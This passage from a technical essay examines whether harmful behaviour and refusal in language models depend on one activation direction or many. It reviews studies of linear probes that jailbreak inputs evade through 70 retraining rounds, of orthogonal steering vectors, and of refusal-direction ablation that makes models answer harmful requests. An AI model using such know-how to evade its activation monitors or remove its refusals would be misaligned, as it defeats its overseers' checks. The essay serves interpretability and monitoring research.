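The second assumption is the most doubtful. In Venkatesh and Kurapath's measurements, Llama-3.1-8B's activations varied appreciably in only about 60 directions. If harmful activations were confined to a similar number of directions, the toy model would predict about 60 rounds, and 70 failures would be evidence against a single direction. But inputs that evade a probe may produce activations outside the directions in which those of ordinary prompts vary.

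The third assumption is pessimistic about how much the probe learns from each miss. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) studies the general process, in which a learner proposes a rule, receives an example that the rule gets wrong, and proposes another. In the simplest case, the learner must find one marked item among n by guessing. If each counterexample only shows that the guessed item is unmarked, the learner may need n − 1 guesses. If the counterexample is chosen at random from the items on which the guess and the truth disagree, it reveals the marked item half the time, so about two wrong guesses are enough on average, however large n is. The activations that evaded Bailey and colleagues' probes were neither random nor chosen to be as uninformative as possible, so neither number applies directly. Each round also supplied many activations,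 which could reveal several errors at once.

The toy engineer, however, corrects each error completely. If each correction only halved the wrong weight, the probe would never become exactly parallel to the causal direction, and an extreme enough activation would always go undetected.

The suggestion that there are more than 70 harmfulness directions comes from a monitor that combined many difference-in-means probes. Here too, one causal direction could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model responds only to the first of three activation values. Harmless activations average (0, 0, 0), and two rounds produce harmful averages of (2, 6, 0) and (2, 0, 6). Because the harmless average is zero, these are also the difference-in-means vectors, and their cosine similarity is only 0.1. A probe along the first vector gives its own harmful average a score of 40 and the other a score of 4, so with a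 threshold of 20, halfway between harmless and harmful, it misses the second group. More rounds could add dozens of nearly orthogonal vectors, even though the model still responds only to the first value.

In this example, all the vectors have a component of 2 along the causal direction. Averaging 70 of them, each with its 6 in a different irrelevant coordinate, would shrink the irrelevant parts and give a vector with a cosine of 0.94 to the causal direction. The same could be tried on real activations. The average of the harmful activations from some rounds should also separate harmful from harmless activations in other rounds if all the misses share one causal direction, but not if the model uses unrelated representations.

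The other probe that Bailey and colleagues retrained was a small neural network, which the linear toy model does not describe. This more flexible classifier did not solve the problem within 70 rounds either. Both results are discouraging for an engineer who hoped that a few rounds of retraining would make a monitor reliable, however many causal directions there are.

### Activations outside the probe's range

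A linear probe scores any activation, including those far from all its training examples, where the score may mean little. If this is why probes fail, a detector of unusual activations should catch what they miss. Such a detector needs only examples of normal use and flags activations that differ from them.

Bailey and colleagues found that detectors of unfamiliar activations caught some of the activations that evaded probes. Others evaded both, so unfamiliarity, at least as these detectors measure it, cannot explain every case.

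The measure is rather crude, however. One of the detectors models normal activations as a single bell-shaped cloud and scores each new activation by its distance from the center, adjusted for the cloud's shape. If normal activations actually lay on a ring, the detector would score the empty middle of the ring as the most normal. Bailey and colleagues also plot benign-looking activations among harmless ones, but the plots show only two of 4,096 dimensions, and points that are close in those two can be far apart in the rest. An activation can therefore pass as normal and still be unlike anything in the probe's training data.

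### A probe that reads recognition

A model doesn't have to represent a request as harmful to give a harmful answer. To explain how to pick a lock, it needs to represent pins and springs, but not the possibility that the person asking is a burglar. A benign-looking activation could mean that the model failed to recognize the harm, and that may be why it answered. In that case, the probe would have no alternative representation of harm to find.

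*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested 200 jailbreak prompts that a model would normally refuse. Ablating a harm direction at a middle layer while the model replied substantially reduced refusals, while ablating it at an early or late layer changed the refusal rate by only 5 to 8 percentage points. This suggests that recognition of harm in the middle layers contributes to refusal, although the ablation could also have damaged the model in other ways. Bailey and colleagues studied models trained to disrupt their own processing of harmful requests. When this safeguard failed, separate probes often scored the activations as benign too, and the researchers suggest that the safeguard had not recognized the harm.

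In Bailey and colleagues' tests, ordinary jailbreaks got the model to give harmful answers, yet the better probes flagged most of the requests. Failure to recognize harm therefore can't fully explain why the jailbreaks worked. The result also makes it unlikely that those probes detected only the model's plan to refuse, which is separable from its recognition of harm.

If the output depends on something other than recognition, monitoring the activations while the model writes its reply should work better than monitoring the request. Bailey and colleagues found that probes on the reply performed better and were harder, though not impossible, to evade. But the 70 rounds of retraining covered only probes that read the last token of the prompt. As *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) points out, such a probe captures how the model has processed the request, not the reply that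 will follow. Even if all 70 misses reflected different representations, these would be representations of the request and would not establish that the model has 70 ways of writing the harmful answer.

### Limits and consistent traces

Attempts to make activations nearly orthogonal to normal ones failed, which shows that not every change to a model's activations preserves its output. Bailey and colleagues measured how far the activations for a given input could move while the output stayed the same. By the time the cosine similarity between the altered and original activations had fallen to about 0.3, the level found between unrelated inputs, the output was mostly incoherent.

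This limit applies to changing the whole activation, which also carries the topic, the language and everything else the reply depends on. A harm direction could account for very little of it. If an activation has length 10 and a component of 1 along some direction, removing that component leaves a vector whose cosine similarity to the original is still 0.995. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about whether a model needs one particular direction.

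Adversarial inputs also change activations in consistent ways. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026) compares normal inputs with inputs where an attacker hid instructions in a retrieved document, using six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. It treats the activations at the last token as a cloud of points and describes the cloud's shape with persistent homology. This method connects all points closer than some distance, gradually increases that distance, and records when clusters merge and when loops appear and close.

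In all six models, the clusters merged at larger distances for adversarial inputs, meaning the points were more spread out. There were usually fewer loops, and they lasted longer, though their number followed no clear trend in the largest model. The pattern also held for attacks designed to evade a different activation-based defense.

These results make it less plausible that an attacker can arrange activations at will. But each measurement describes a sample of 4,096 activations, so a perfect score at telling the samples apart does not show that a monitor would work on single requests. Fay and colleagues trained ordinary linear classifiers on single activations from Mistral 7B, one of the six models. Logistic regression was at least 99.5% accurate at four of the five layers they tested, but the activations were not selected to evade the classifiers.

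A consistent shape also doesn't imply a common direction, because persistent homology uses only the distances between points, so moving or rotating the whole cloud of activations leaves the result unchanged. Two attacks could therefore send activations to different regions and still produce the same shape. The shape also doesn't necessarily reflect harmful output. Attacks that models carried out and attacks they ignored both scored higher than normal inputs on a related measure of local spread in the middle layers, while attacks they refused occupied a more compressed region.

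## Steering experiments that find hundreds of directions for one behavior

Text changes a model's activations only indirectly, but in a steering experiment researchers add a vector of their choice directly. They can therefore search for as many vectors with the same effect as the space allows. Jacob G-W (2024), in *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, did this for a harmless behavior, answering in computer code. He reported more than 800 vectors, all at right angles to one another, that each produced the behavior in a small model. This seems at first to rule out a single direction for code.

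### The code-writing vectors

The model was Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose activations are vectors of 2,048 numbers, so at most 2,048 vectors can be mutually orthogonal. Jacob G-W started from a vector found with Mack and Turner's search method, which looks for vectors of a fixed length, in this case 7, that change the activations several layers later as much as possible. The method does not target any particular behavior, but one of the vectors it found, added at layer 8, happened to make the model respond in Python.

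Jacob G-W then fitted new vectors at layer 8, one after another. An optimizer adjusted each one to produce nearly the same average activation at layer 16 as the original vector did on the same prompt. After every step, it removed any part of the new vector that lay along an earlier one, which kept the vectors orthogonal. Because the method required the layer 16 activations to nearly match, the only surprising result is that so many orthogonal vectors could produce them.

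The procedure produced 1,558 vectors before new ones began to shrink to zero. Jacob G-W judged them mainly by reading the model's replies. Up to somewhere in the 800s, most vectors made the model write code on different types of prompts, usually in Python but sometimes in another language such as JavaScript. The effect then weakened, and from about the 1,030th vector most replies were no longer code. Until about the 700th, the new vectors also produced next-token probabilities that closely matched those produced by the original vector.

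The new vectors had a length of about 20, compared with 7 for the original. When Jacob G-W shortened some of them to 7, the model stopped writing code and responded as it normally would.

Jacob G-W proposed two explanations but was not fully convinced by either. One is redundancy. If a model represents more features than it has dimensions, their directions must overlap and can interfere. A common feature such as code has to combine with many others, so the model might keep several directions for it and use whichever interferes least. More common features should then have more vectors. The next-token probabilities seemed to support this, because two rarer behaviors, speaking as an alien species and posing a science problem, had fewer close matches. But Jacob G-W later noticed that these behaviors also had about 800 working vectors, and that the comparison, made at one token position on one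 prompt, had been misleading.

The other explanation is that the vectors push activations outside the range the model normally produces, and work there through accidents of its computation. Their length is consistent with this explanation, although the optimization did not favor shorter vectors. Jacob G-W objected that accidents should not generalize across prompts or vary in number between behaviors. The correction weakens the second objection. A direct test would be to let the model write code without steering and check whether any of the vectors are strongly present in its activations.

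The totals are about 800 directions for such different behaviors, which suggests that the number depends more on the model's width or the search procedure than on how the model represents code.

### A small share of one direction

A commenter on the post suggested a more modest explanation. Suppose the model has a single direction d for code, and any vector with a large enough component along d makes it write code. Many vectors can share such a component and still be orthogonal to each other. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, yet both have a component of 1 along the first axis.

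To see how many such vectors there can be, let d and the mutually orthogonal vectors u₁, …, uₘ all have length one. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of d's components along the u's cannot add up to more than d's own squared length:

(u₁·d)² + (u₂·d)² + … + (uₘ·d)² ≤ 1

If each u has a cosine of at least δ with d, the left side is at least mδ², and therefore

m ≤ 1/δ²

At most 11 orthogonal vectors can each have a cosine of 0.3 with the same direction d, but 800 can each have a cosine of 1/√800, or about 0.035. Each of the 800 is then about 88 degrees from d and looks unrelated to it. At length 20, however, each still pushes the activation 20 × 0.035 = 0.7 along d. The original vector, at length 7, needs a cosine of only 0.1 to give the same push. Shortening the new vectors to length 7 reduces their push to about 0.25. If the model starts writing code at a push somewhere between 0.25 and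 0.7, this also explains why the shortened vectors failed.

More vectors fit if they are only nearly orthogonal. Suppose no two of them have a cosine above ε, where ε is smaller than δ². Their sum has a component of at least mδ along d, and its squared length is at most m + m(m − 1)ε. Since a component cannot be longer than the vector itself,

m²δ² ≤ m + m(m − 1)ε

which gives

m ≤ (1 − ε)/(δ² − ε)

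With δ = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, the limit rises from 11 to 12. A looser limit from the comments on the post is 23. Once ε exceeds δ², the limit disappears, and the possible number of vectors grows exponentially with the dimension. For 800 code vectors, δ² is 0.00125, so slight departures from orthogonality could matter. Jacob G-W's vectors were orthogonal up to rounding error, so the stricter limit applies to them.

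The same commenter worried that the explanation might imply that too many random vectors would work. A random direction in 2,048 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.022 with d, positive or negative, and about one in 18 has a cosine above 0.035. If a push of 0.7 along d were enough by itself, about one in 18 random vectors of length 20 should make the model write code.

One possible explanation is that a random vector's component orthogonal to d usually disrupts the model, while the optimizer selects vectors whose orthogonal component disrupts it little. This component would account for more than 99.8% of each code vector's squared length. The commenter still found it puzzling that so many different orthogonal components could have so little effect.

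### Averages of the vectors

If the vectors share a component, averaging them should preserve it and shrink the rest. Jacob G-W initially found that the average of the first 20 vectors did not produce code, which seemed to refute a shared direction. Another commenter pointed out that averaging n orthogonal vectors of equal length divides the length by √n. The average of 20 vectors of length 20 is therefore only about 4.5 long, and single vectors had already failed at a length of 7. Jacob G-W then multiplied the averages by √n to restore their length, and they produced code.

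This favors a shared direction over separate mechanisms. If each vector triggered its own mechanism, and each mechanism needed a vector longer than 7, then a rescaled average of 20 vectors should trigger none of them, because each vector contributes a length of only 4.5. But if all the vectors have a component of 0.7 along d, the rescaled average has a component of 3.1 along d, more than four times that of any single vector.

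The simplest version of this account still doesn't explain why the original average failed. If twenty vectors each have a component of 0.7 along d, their average has the same component. The average should therefore have worked without rescaling if only that component mattered.

Length may also matter because each later block normalizes the activation before using it. Adding a vector of length 20 at right angles to an activation of length 20 gives a sum of length 28, and after normalization the original content is 71% as strong. A long vector could therefore weaken the signals that favor an ordinary reply while pushing the model slightly towards code. Nobody has shown that this happens here, but it would explain why the push and the length both matter.

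Rescaled averages worked less well for other behaviors. Averages of the alien-species vectors kept some of the original tone but drifted from the prompt's topic. Averages of the science-problem vectors sometimes produced a science problem and sometimes a different behavior. A single shared direction therefore explains the code vectors better than it explains the others.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another way the rest of a vector can matter. For each input, the paper defines an axis from the representation of the current output to that of a fluent output expressing the desired concept. A space of d dimensions holds at most d orthogonal directions, so if a model has more concepts than dimensions, some of them must overlap. The part of a steering vector perpendicular to the axis can therefore contain some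 of the target concept or some of its competing concepts.

Suppose the axis is (1, 0), the concept's own direction is (0.8, 0.6), and the concept appears in the output when the component along its direction exceeds 1.5. The steering vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1) go equally far along the axis, but their components along the concept's direction are 2.2 and 1.0, so only the first one works. Gao and colleagues report evidence of this pattern in experiments on 100 concepts and several models. They keep the idea of one direction per concept, and in the example a single direction explains both outcomes. Their results suggest that what lies at right angles to the axis is not all inert noise.

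### Convergence in later layers

Another commenter steered the model with the code vectors on an everyday question and compared the activations at layer 16. Most of the activations had high cosine similarity with the one the first vector produced, while activations steered with random vectors had low similarity. The last vectors in the series produced less similar activations and were also less reliable at producing code.

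This is consistent with the vectors entering one computation at different points, but the optimizer had selected them for agreeing at layer 16. They also agree on a prompt not used in the fitting, but that doesn't show that the model itself keeps hundreds of representations of code and merges them later.

Even a linear layer can make orthogonal vectors nearly parallel. If a layer multiplies the first number of each activation by 10, it turns (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.98. Two vectors that are orthogonal at layer 8 may therefore have almost the same effect by layer 16.

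In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) found that different steering vectors can converge on similar effects without being trained to do so. They trained each vector in a separate run, at a single layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. The vector at layer 14, for example, raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 14.3% to 40.0%. The change caused by an early vector became nearly orthogonal to the vectors trained at later layers as it passed through the network. But by the end of the network, the average changes caused by vectors at all layers except the last had cosine similarities of at least 0.75 with each other.

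The vector at the last layer caused a different change, with a cosine of only about 0.21 to the changes the other vectors caused. It mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with the word "To". Adding that word to the prompt, without any steering, gave about three quarters of the same improvement. The angle between the vectors would not have been enough to show distinct mechanisms, but Sinii and colleagues also traced what the vectors did inside the model, which provides good evidence for them.

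They also tried to find orthogonal substitutes for a vector that already worked. Citing Jacob G-W's result, they trained two vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be orthogonal to the original, and neither performed as well. We would expect this if training had brought the original close to the best direction. If the original had a cosine of 0.9 with the best direction, any vector orthogonal to the original could have a cosine of at most √(1 − 0.81), or about 0.44, with the best direction. Jacob G-W's original vector came from a search for large changes of any kind, so it may have been far from the best direction for code, which would allow vectors orthogonal to it to work well too.

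The two studies also measured success differently. One checked whether the reply was code, so a weak vector could count as a success if it was just strong enough to produce it. The other measured accuracy on mathematics problems, which can show partial success.

### More than 200 directions for another behavior

Mack later used a related search method to study a behavior more relevant to safety, answering requests that a model would normally refuse. Of 512 vectors for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, 240 passed a threshold on a score based on how the model begins its reply. These 240 vectors were linearly independent, meaning that none was a linear combination of the others, but they were not orthogonal. The absolute cosine similarity between pairs averaged 0.36. Mack conservatively put the number of independent directions at more than 200.

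Linear independence is a much weaker property than orthogonality. The vectors (1, 0, 0), (1, 0.1, 0) and (1, 0, 0.1) are linearly independent although they point in almost the same direction. Mack also reported that the matrix formed by the 240 vectors had a condition number of about 38, as evidence that they were not confined to a few dimensions, but this doesn't count against a shared direction either. If 240 vectors each had a cosine of 0.6 with one direction, and their remaining components were all orthogonal to each other, their pairwise cosines would be 0.36. Their condition number would be about 12, and a lower number indicates more independence by this measure.

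Mack tested whether the 240 vectors were copies of one true direction with unrelated noise. If they were, their average should outperform almost all of them. Mack rescaled the average to the standard length and compared it with the individual vectors, both by adding them to the activations and by ablating their directions. Higher scores mean more compliance.

| Intervention | Mean of individual vectors | Best individual vector | Average vector |
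|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 7.9 | 14.2 | 9.8 |
| Ablation | −2.4 | 5.9 | 7.3 |

Adding the average vector worked better than adding a typical one, but much less well than adding the best one. Ablating the average vector worked better than ablating any of the individual vectors. Mack suggested that the model's refusals depend largely on one primary direction, which it normally uses when it processes harmful requests, but that adding any of several secondary directions can also make it comply.

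Mack called the evidence suggestive, and the score is a rough proxy for what the model goes on to write. The best of 240 results is also partly due to luck. Still, the difference between addition and ablation is informative, because if the vectors were just one direction plus noise, their average would do better in both tests.

Mack also distinguished several representations of one concept from representations of several related concepts. If the vectors led to interpretably different kinds of compliance, finding many of them might mean only that "answering requests that it would normally refuse" is a broad description. The same may be true of the code vectors, since some produced JavaScript rather than Python.

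### Near-orthogonal vectors from ordinary methods

Steering vectors can differ in direction and perform similarly even when researchers don't impose orthogonality. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, extracted vectors with seven types of prompts. The vectors often pointed in different directions, but all seven types had a positive effect on average, and none clearly outperformed the rest. The effect on individual inputs varied widely and was often the opposite of the intended one, so two vectors with similar average effects may not do the same thing.

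In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-4B to write scientific abstracts in the style of particular authors. They computed one vector for each author by subtracting activations on the model's own neutral abstracts from activations on the author's abstracts for the same papers. They also trained a network to predict a vector from three of the author's abstracts. The average cosine similarity between the two kinds of vector ranged from −0.05 to −0.03 across the three layers they compared. A classifier nevertheless attributed 34.5% of the abstracts written with the computed vectors to the right author, and 35.0% of those written with the predicted vectors.

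Popp and colleagues conclude that at least two unrelated directions can control style, though they do not rule out a privileged direction. But orthogonal vectors can still be related. With m = 2, the earlier bound allows both vectors to have a cosine of 0.71 with the same third direction, so half of each vector's squared length could lie along it.

The effects were also small. The classifier correctly attributed 31.0% of the abstracts generated without information about the author, and 53.2% of the authors' real abstracts. In a test set of 203 abstracts, the two kinds of steering produced seven and eight additional correct attributions. Popp and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the vectors captured individual authors or just made the text more like human writing.

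The computed and predicted vectors were also not interchangeable. When Popp and colleagues applied the computed vectors at all 36 layers, accuracy on their validation set fell to 2.5%. The predicted vectors, also applied at all 36 layers, reached 35.0% on the test set. The network had learned how strongly to intervene at each layer, while the computed vectors all used the same strength. Two vectors can therefore match on one measure under favorable settings but behave very differently under others.

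### What a count can establish

A large number of orthogonal vectors could come from one mechanism or from many. Suppose a model has 800 mechanisms for code, each of which responds to a different axis, and it writes code when the sum of their outputs is large enough. The sum grows fastest in the direction that points equally along all 800 axes. Each axis has a cosine of 1/√800, or 0.035, with that direction, which is the same figure that the single-direction explanation gives.

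If separate mechanisms contribute to a common output, rescaled averages of the 800 vectors would also work, because the contributions add up. Jacob G-W's test with averages is therefore evidence against separate mechanisms only if each has its own threshold to cross. Any smooth score for how much a reply resembles code has a direction of steepest increase, whatever produces the score. Any small enough vector that raises the score in proportion to its length must have a positive component along that direction.

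The number of vectors also depends on how long researchers allow them to be. If the behavior requires a push of at least p along d, and no vector is longer than L, the number of orthogonal vectors that can work through d is at most

(L/p)²

With L = 20 and p = 0.7, the limit is about 816. Doubling the permitted length would quadruple the limit, up to the dimension of the space, even though the model had not changed.

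The same formula can be used to test whether the vectors all work through d. Researchers could estimate d as the difference in means between code and ordinary prose, then measure how large a push along d alone makes the model write code. If it took a push of 2, at most 100 orthogonal vectors of length 20 could work through d, so finding 800 working vectors would show that they didn't all work through d alone. Starting the search from a vector close to d should also leave fewer substitutes. If the starting vector had a cosine of 0.9 with d, only about 150 other orthogonal vectors could have a cosine of 0.035 with d.

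Even finding more vectors than the limit would not show how many mechanisms there are, because the extra vectors might all act through one other direction or through the disruption that long vectors cause. It also would not show which vectors the model itself uses, as Venkatesh and Kurapath argue about steering vectors in general. Only ablation experiments, with a criterion such as representational independence, can distinguish separate mechanisms.

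## Refusal as one direction, a cone or several independent directions

Several research groups have run ablation experiments of this kind on refusal. Refusal is relevant to harmful behavior because a chat model that stops refusing harmful requests usually answers them. If refusal depends on several mechanisms, there may be several ways for it to fail.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues claimed that a single direction mediates refusal, meaning that ablating it stops a model from refusing harmful instructions and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. They tested 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, using 100 harmful instructions for ablation and 100 harmless ones for addition. They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Since a reply without these phrases could still be nonsense,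 they also had a second model judge whether each reply was harmful.

Ablation did not seem to damage the models' general abilities. On standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, all but two of the 13 models scored within the margin of error of their original results. Scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Arditi and colleagues point out that some of its questions concern misinformation and stereotypes, which are close to what models refuse to discuss.

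This shows that each model has at least one direction with both effects, but not that it has only one. Arditi and colleagues describe the result as an existence proof. They say that the meaning of the direction is unclear and that it could represent harm or danger instead of refusal. Other researchers have since separated harm from refusal.

In some models, refusal partly survived the ablation. The Llama 2 models come with a default system prompt, standing instructions that include safety guidelines. The ablated 7B model answered 22.6% of harmful requests with this prompt and 79.9% without it. The ablated 70B model answered 4.4% with it and 62.9% without it. The differences were much smaller in the Qwen models. So in Llama 2, either something besides the ablated direction supports refusal, or that direction only approximates the real one and the system prompt strengthens what remains.

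### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues asked whether one direction is enough by searching for others. They require a refusal direction to have two properties:

- **Monotonic scaling:** the more of the direction one adds to the activations, the more likely the model is to refuse, and subtracting it has the opposite effect.
- **Surgical ablation:** ablating the direction makes the model answer harmful prompts that it previously refused, while its behavior on harmless prompts stays the same.

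The researchers found vectors with these properties using gradient descent, which starts from a random vector and adjusts it step by step, instead of subtracting averages. These directions had fewer side effects than difference-in-means directions. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the new direction lowered it to 56.7. Across seven models, the drop was about 40% smaller on average with the new directions.

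They then looked for whole regions of refusal directions. Let b₁, …, b_N be mutually orthogonal vectors of length one. The cone they span is

R_N = {λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0}

without the zero vector. If b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane where neither number is negative. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). Negative coefficients are excluded because subtracting a refusal direction would work against refusal. The set is a concept cone if every direction in it has both refusal properties.

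A cone contains infinitely many directions, so Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 unit vectors uniformly from each cone, ablated them one at a time and measured how often the model answered harmful requests. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Adding sampled vectors also induced refusal.

There is no sharp boundary at five dimensions, however. As the number of dimensions grew, the least effective vectors in the sample became much less effective, and in Gemma 2 2B performance dropped significantly beyond four dimensions. Performance declined less in larger Qwen models than in smaller ones. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that larger models have room for more distinct directions because their activations are wider, with 5,120 numbers in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model.

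Could a single direction still explain a cone? For steering, it could. Let d be the direction through the middle of the cone, (b₁ + … + b_N)/√N. Any vector r of length one in the cone then satisfies

r·d = (λ₁ + … + λ_N)/√N ≥ 1/√N

because non-negative numbers whose squares add up to 1 must themselves add up to at least 1. In a five-dimensional cone, every direction has a cosine of at least 0.45 with d. Adding enough of any of them would therefore cause refusal even if the model responded only to d, just as hundreds of orthogonal vectors could produce code by sharing a small component. The cosine is lowest for the basis vectors b₁, …, b_N, and Wollschläger and colleagues observed that these tend to fail first.

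The ablation results are harder to explain this way. Suppose a harmful request produces a signal of strength c along d and no other signal in the N-dimensional cone. Ablating b₁ leaves a signal of c(1 − 1/N) along d, which is half the original in a two-dimensional cone but 80% in a five-dimensional one. If ablating one basis vector of a five-dimensional cone stops refusal, then either losing a fifth of the signal along d is enough to stop it or the model responds to more than d.

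Another experiment suggests that the directions are not fully interchangeable. For Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues drew several directions from a four-dimensional cone and counted a harmful request as answered if ablating any one of them worked. For comparison, they ablated a single direction and randomly sampled the same number of replies. Using different directions led to more answered requests when there were few attempts, but the advantage disappeared with many. Different directions therefore seem to matter for somewhat different requests, although the experiment covers only one small model.

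### Why orthogonal directions can interact

If two directions r and v are orthogonal, ablating v leaves the component of an activation x along r unchanged:

r·(x − (v·x)v) = r·x

This holds only at the point of ablation, because later layers can mix the two.

To check this, Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction. They ablated each direction in turn and tracked the cosine similarity between the other and the activations at the last token of 128 harmful instructions. In later layers, ablating either direction weakened the other.

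Representational independence, the criterion they propose to exclude such links, requires that at every layer l under study,

cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, r) = cos(x⁽ˡ⁾ after ablating v, r)

cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, v) = cos(x⁽ˡ⁾ after ablating r, v)

The activations on the right come from a run with the ablation applied at every layer, so they include any indirect effects of earlier layers.

Exact equality is slightly too strict, because a cosine also depends on the length of the activation. For example, the activation (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.6 with (1, 0). Setting the second number to zero raises the cosine to 1, although the first number hasn't changed. In a real model, one direction usually accounts for a small part of an activation's length, so removing it changes the cosine much less. The search also penalized differences between the two sides without forbidding them, so the directions it found are only approximately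 independent. This was at the last token of harmful prompts, and the directions may not be independent elsewhere.

With this penalty, Wollschläger and colleagues found several refusal directions, each independent of the difference-in-means direction and of the directions found before it. Ablating any one of them made models answer harmful requests significantly more often than ablating a random vector, but the directions found later had weaker effects. This could mean that a model has only a few such directions, or that the search became harder with each added constraint.

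In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more independent directions together worked better, with little further gain beyond four. Ablating four or more was more effective than ablating the difference-in-means direction alone. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such improvement. Certain changes to a request's text also weakened one of the independent directions, so ordinary input, as well as direct edits, can change its strength.

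### Independent inputs to one decision

From these results, Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that multiple independent mechanisms drive refusal. Whether this is right depends on what counts as a mechanism. Suppose separate parts of a model write the numbers a and b into the activation, and a later layer makes the model refuse whenever a + b is greater than 3. The two numbers don't influence each other.

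| Activation (a, b) | No ablation | Ablate a | Ablate b | Ablate both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | refuses | answers | answers | answers |
| (2, 4) | refuses | refuses | answers | answers |
| (4, 4) | refuses | refuses | refuses | answers |

In this toy model, the directions of a and b are representationally independent, and ablating both stops more refusals than ablating either one alone. Wollschläger and colleagues obtained the same results, but the toy model makes only one decision. It makes that decision along a single direction, (0.71, 0.71), because a + b is proportional to the activation's component along that direction.

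Suppose a model had two complete mechanisms and refused whenever a *or* b was greater than 1. It would still refuse all three requests if either direction were ablated alone. If real models worked this way and most harmful requests activated both mechanisms, ablating one independent direction should have had little effect. Ablating single directions did reduce refusals, so the results fit a shared decision with several inputs better than two complete mechanisms. Two complete mechanisms remain possible if many requests activate only one of them.

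Wollschläger and colleagues note that they optimized all their directions for the same target responses, which may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They generated these responses by adding or ablating the difference-in-means direction, so every new direction had to reproduce that direction's effects. They also can't rule out that other regions of activation space mediate refusal.

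### A dominant direction and smaller ones that feed it

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, found a similar arrangement by a different route. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct additional safety training and studied how its activations changed. For each layer, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the activation after training from the activation x before it:

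x(after) ≈ Wx + b

The matrix W − I, where I leaves every vector unchanged, describes how the change depends on x. Pan and colleagues split this matrix into orthogonal directions, ranked them by size, and counted how many they needed to account for a chosen share of the change. When the model was trained to imitate example refusals, one direction was enough in the first ten layers. The number peaked around layer 20 and fell back to one at the last layer. When the training instead used pairs of preferred and rejected responses, the number was still rising at the last layer.

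In later layers, the largest, or dominant, direction predicted refusal about as well as a probe. Ablating it at layer 25 removed the ability to refuse that the model had gained from the training. The smaller directions responded to features of particular jailbreaks. One at layer 14 responded to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical", and another to mentions of ChatGPT. Ablating one of the smaller directions stopped the model from refusing one type of jailbreak, but it still refused others.

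Pan and colleagues also measured how much the directions at layer 14 contributed to the dominant direction at layer 25. The dominant direction at layer 14 scored 0.52, while the three smaller ones they list scored between −0.11 and 0.09. Most of the signal therefore came from the dominant direction at layer 14 and the smaller ones adjusted it, which again looks like several inputs to one decision.

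Suppressing most of the smaller directions while keeping the dominant one reduced refusals, as expected if the smaller directions feed into the dominant one. But the activations' components along the dominant direction moved away from those of harmless prompts, when they should have moved closer if the model had simply lost its signal of harm. Suppressing many directions may have pushed the activations outside their usual range, although Pan and colleagues report that the model's general abilities did not suffer.

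The method detects only directions that safety training changed. The starting model had already received some safety training, and Pan and colleagues note that its existing features, such as the ability to recognize toxic text, might not appear in the results. Their count may therefore omit some directions involved in refusal.

### Directions that point roughly the same way

Both of these studies looked for orthogonal directions. Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026) argue in *SOM Directions Are Better than One* that restricting the search in this way can discard related directions that represent different aspects of refusal. They suggest that refusal may occupy a manifold, a curved surface in activation space, which no single straight line can describe.

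They approximated this surface with a self-organizing map, which spreads a grid of points over a set of data so that neighboring points on the grid cover neighboring regions of the data. They placed 16 points among the activations of 4,000 harmful prompts and subtracted the average harmless activation from each point. This gave 16 directions, many of them moderately or strongly aligned with each other and with the difference-in-means direction, which the method approximately reproduces when it uses only one point.

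In all eight models, ablating two to seven of these directions was more effective than ablating the single direction. The share of harmful requests that Llama 3 8B answered rose from 15% to 88%, while for Qwen2.5 3B it rose only from 88% to 94%. The effect generally grew with the number of directions, though some models peaked at five or six. Part of the advantage may come from selection, since Piras and colleagues searched for the best combination of directions and then reported the best result across the numbers of directions they tried.

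A larger effect from more directions does not require a manifold. Suppose that refusal depends on a single direction u, and that each estimated direction has a cosine of 0.7 with u. The remainder of each estimate might reflect the topic of the prompts it came from. If these remainders are orthogonal to one another, removing k of the estimates together leaves

(1 − 0.49)/(1 + 0.49(k − 1))

of an activation's component along u, provided that the activation has no other component among the removed directions. This is 51% for one estimate, 34% for two and 13% for seven. The estimates would have a cosine of 0.49 with each other, so they would also look like moderately aligned aspects of refusal.

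An experiment could test this explanation by estimating the common component of all 16 directions and ablating only that component. If this worked as well as ablating seven directions, a manifold would not be needed to explain the results. If it worked much less well, the differences between the directions would have to matter.

### Different reasons to refuse

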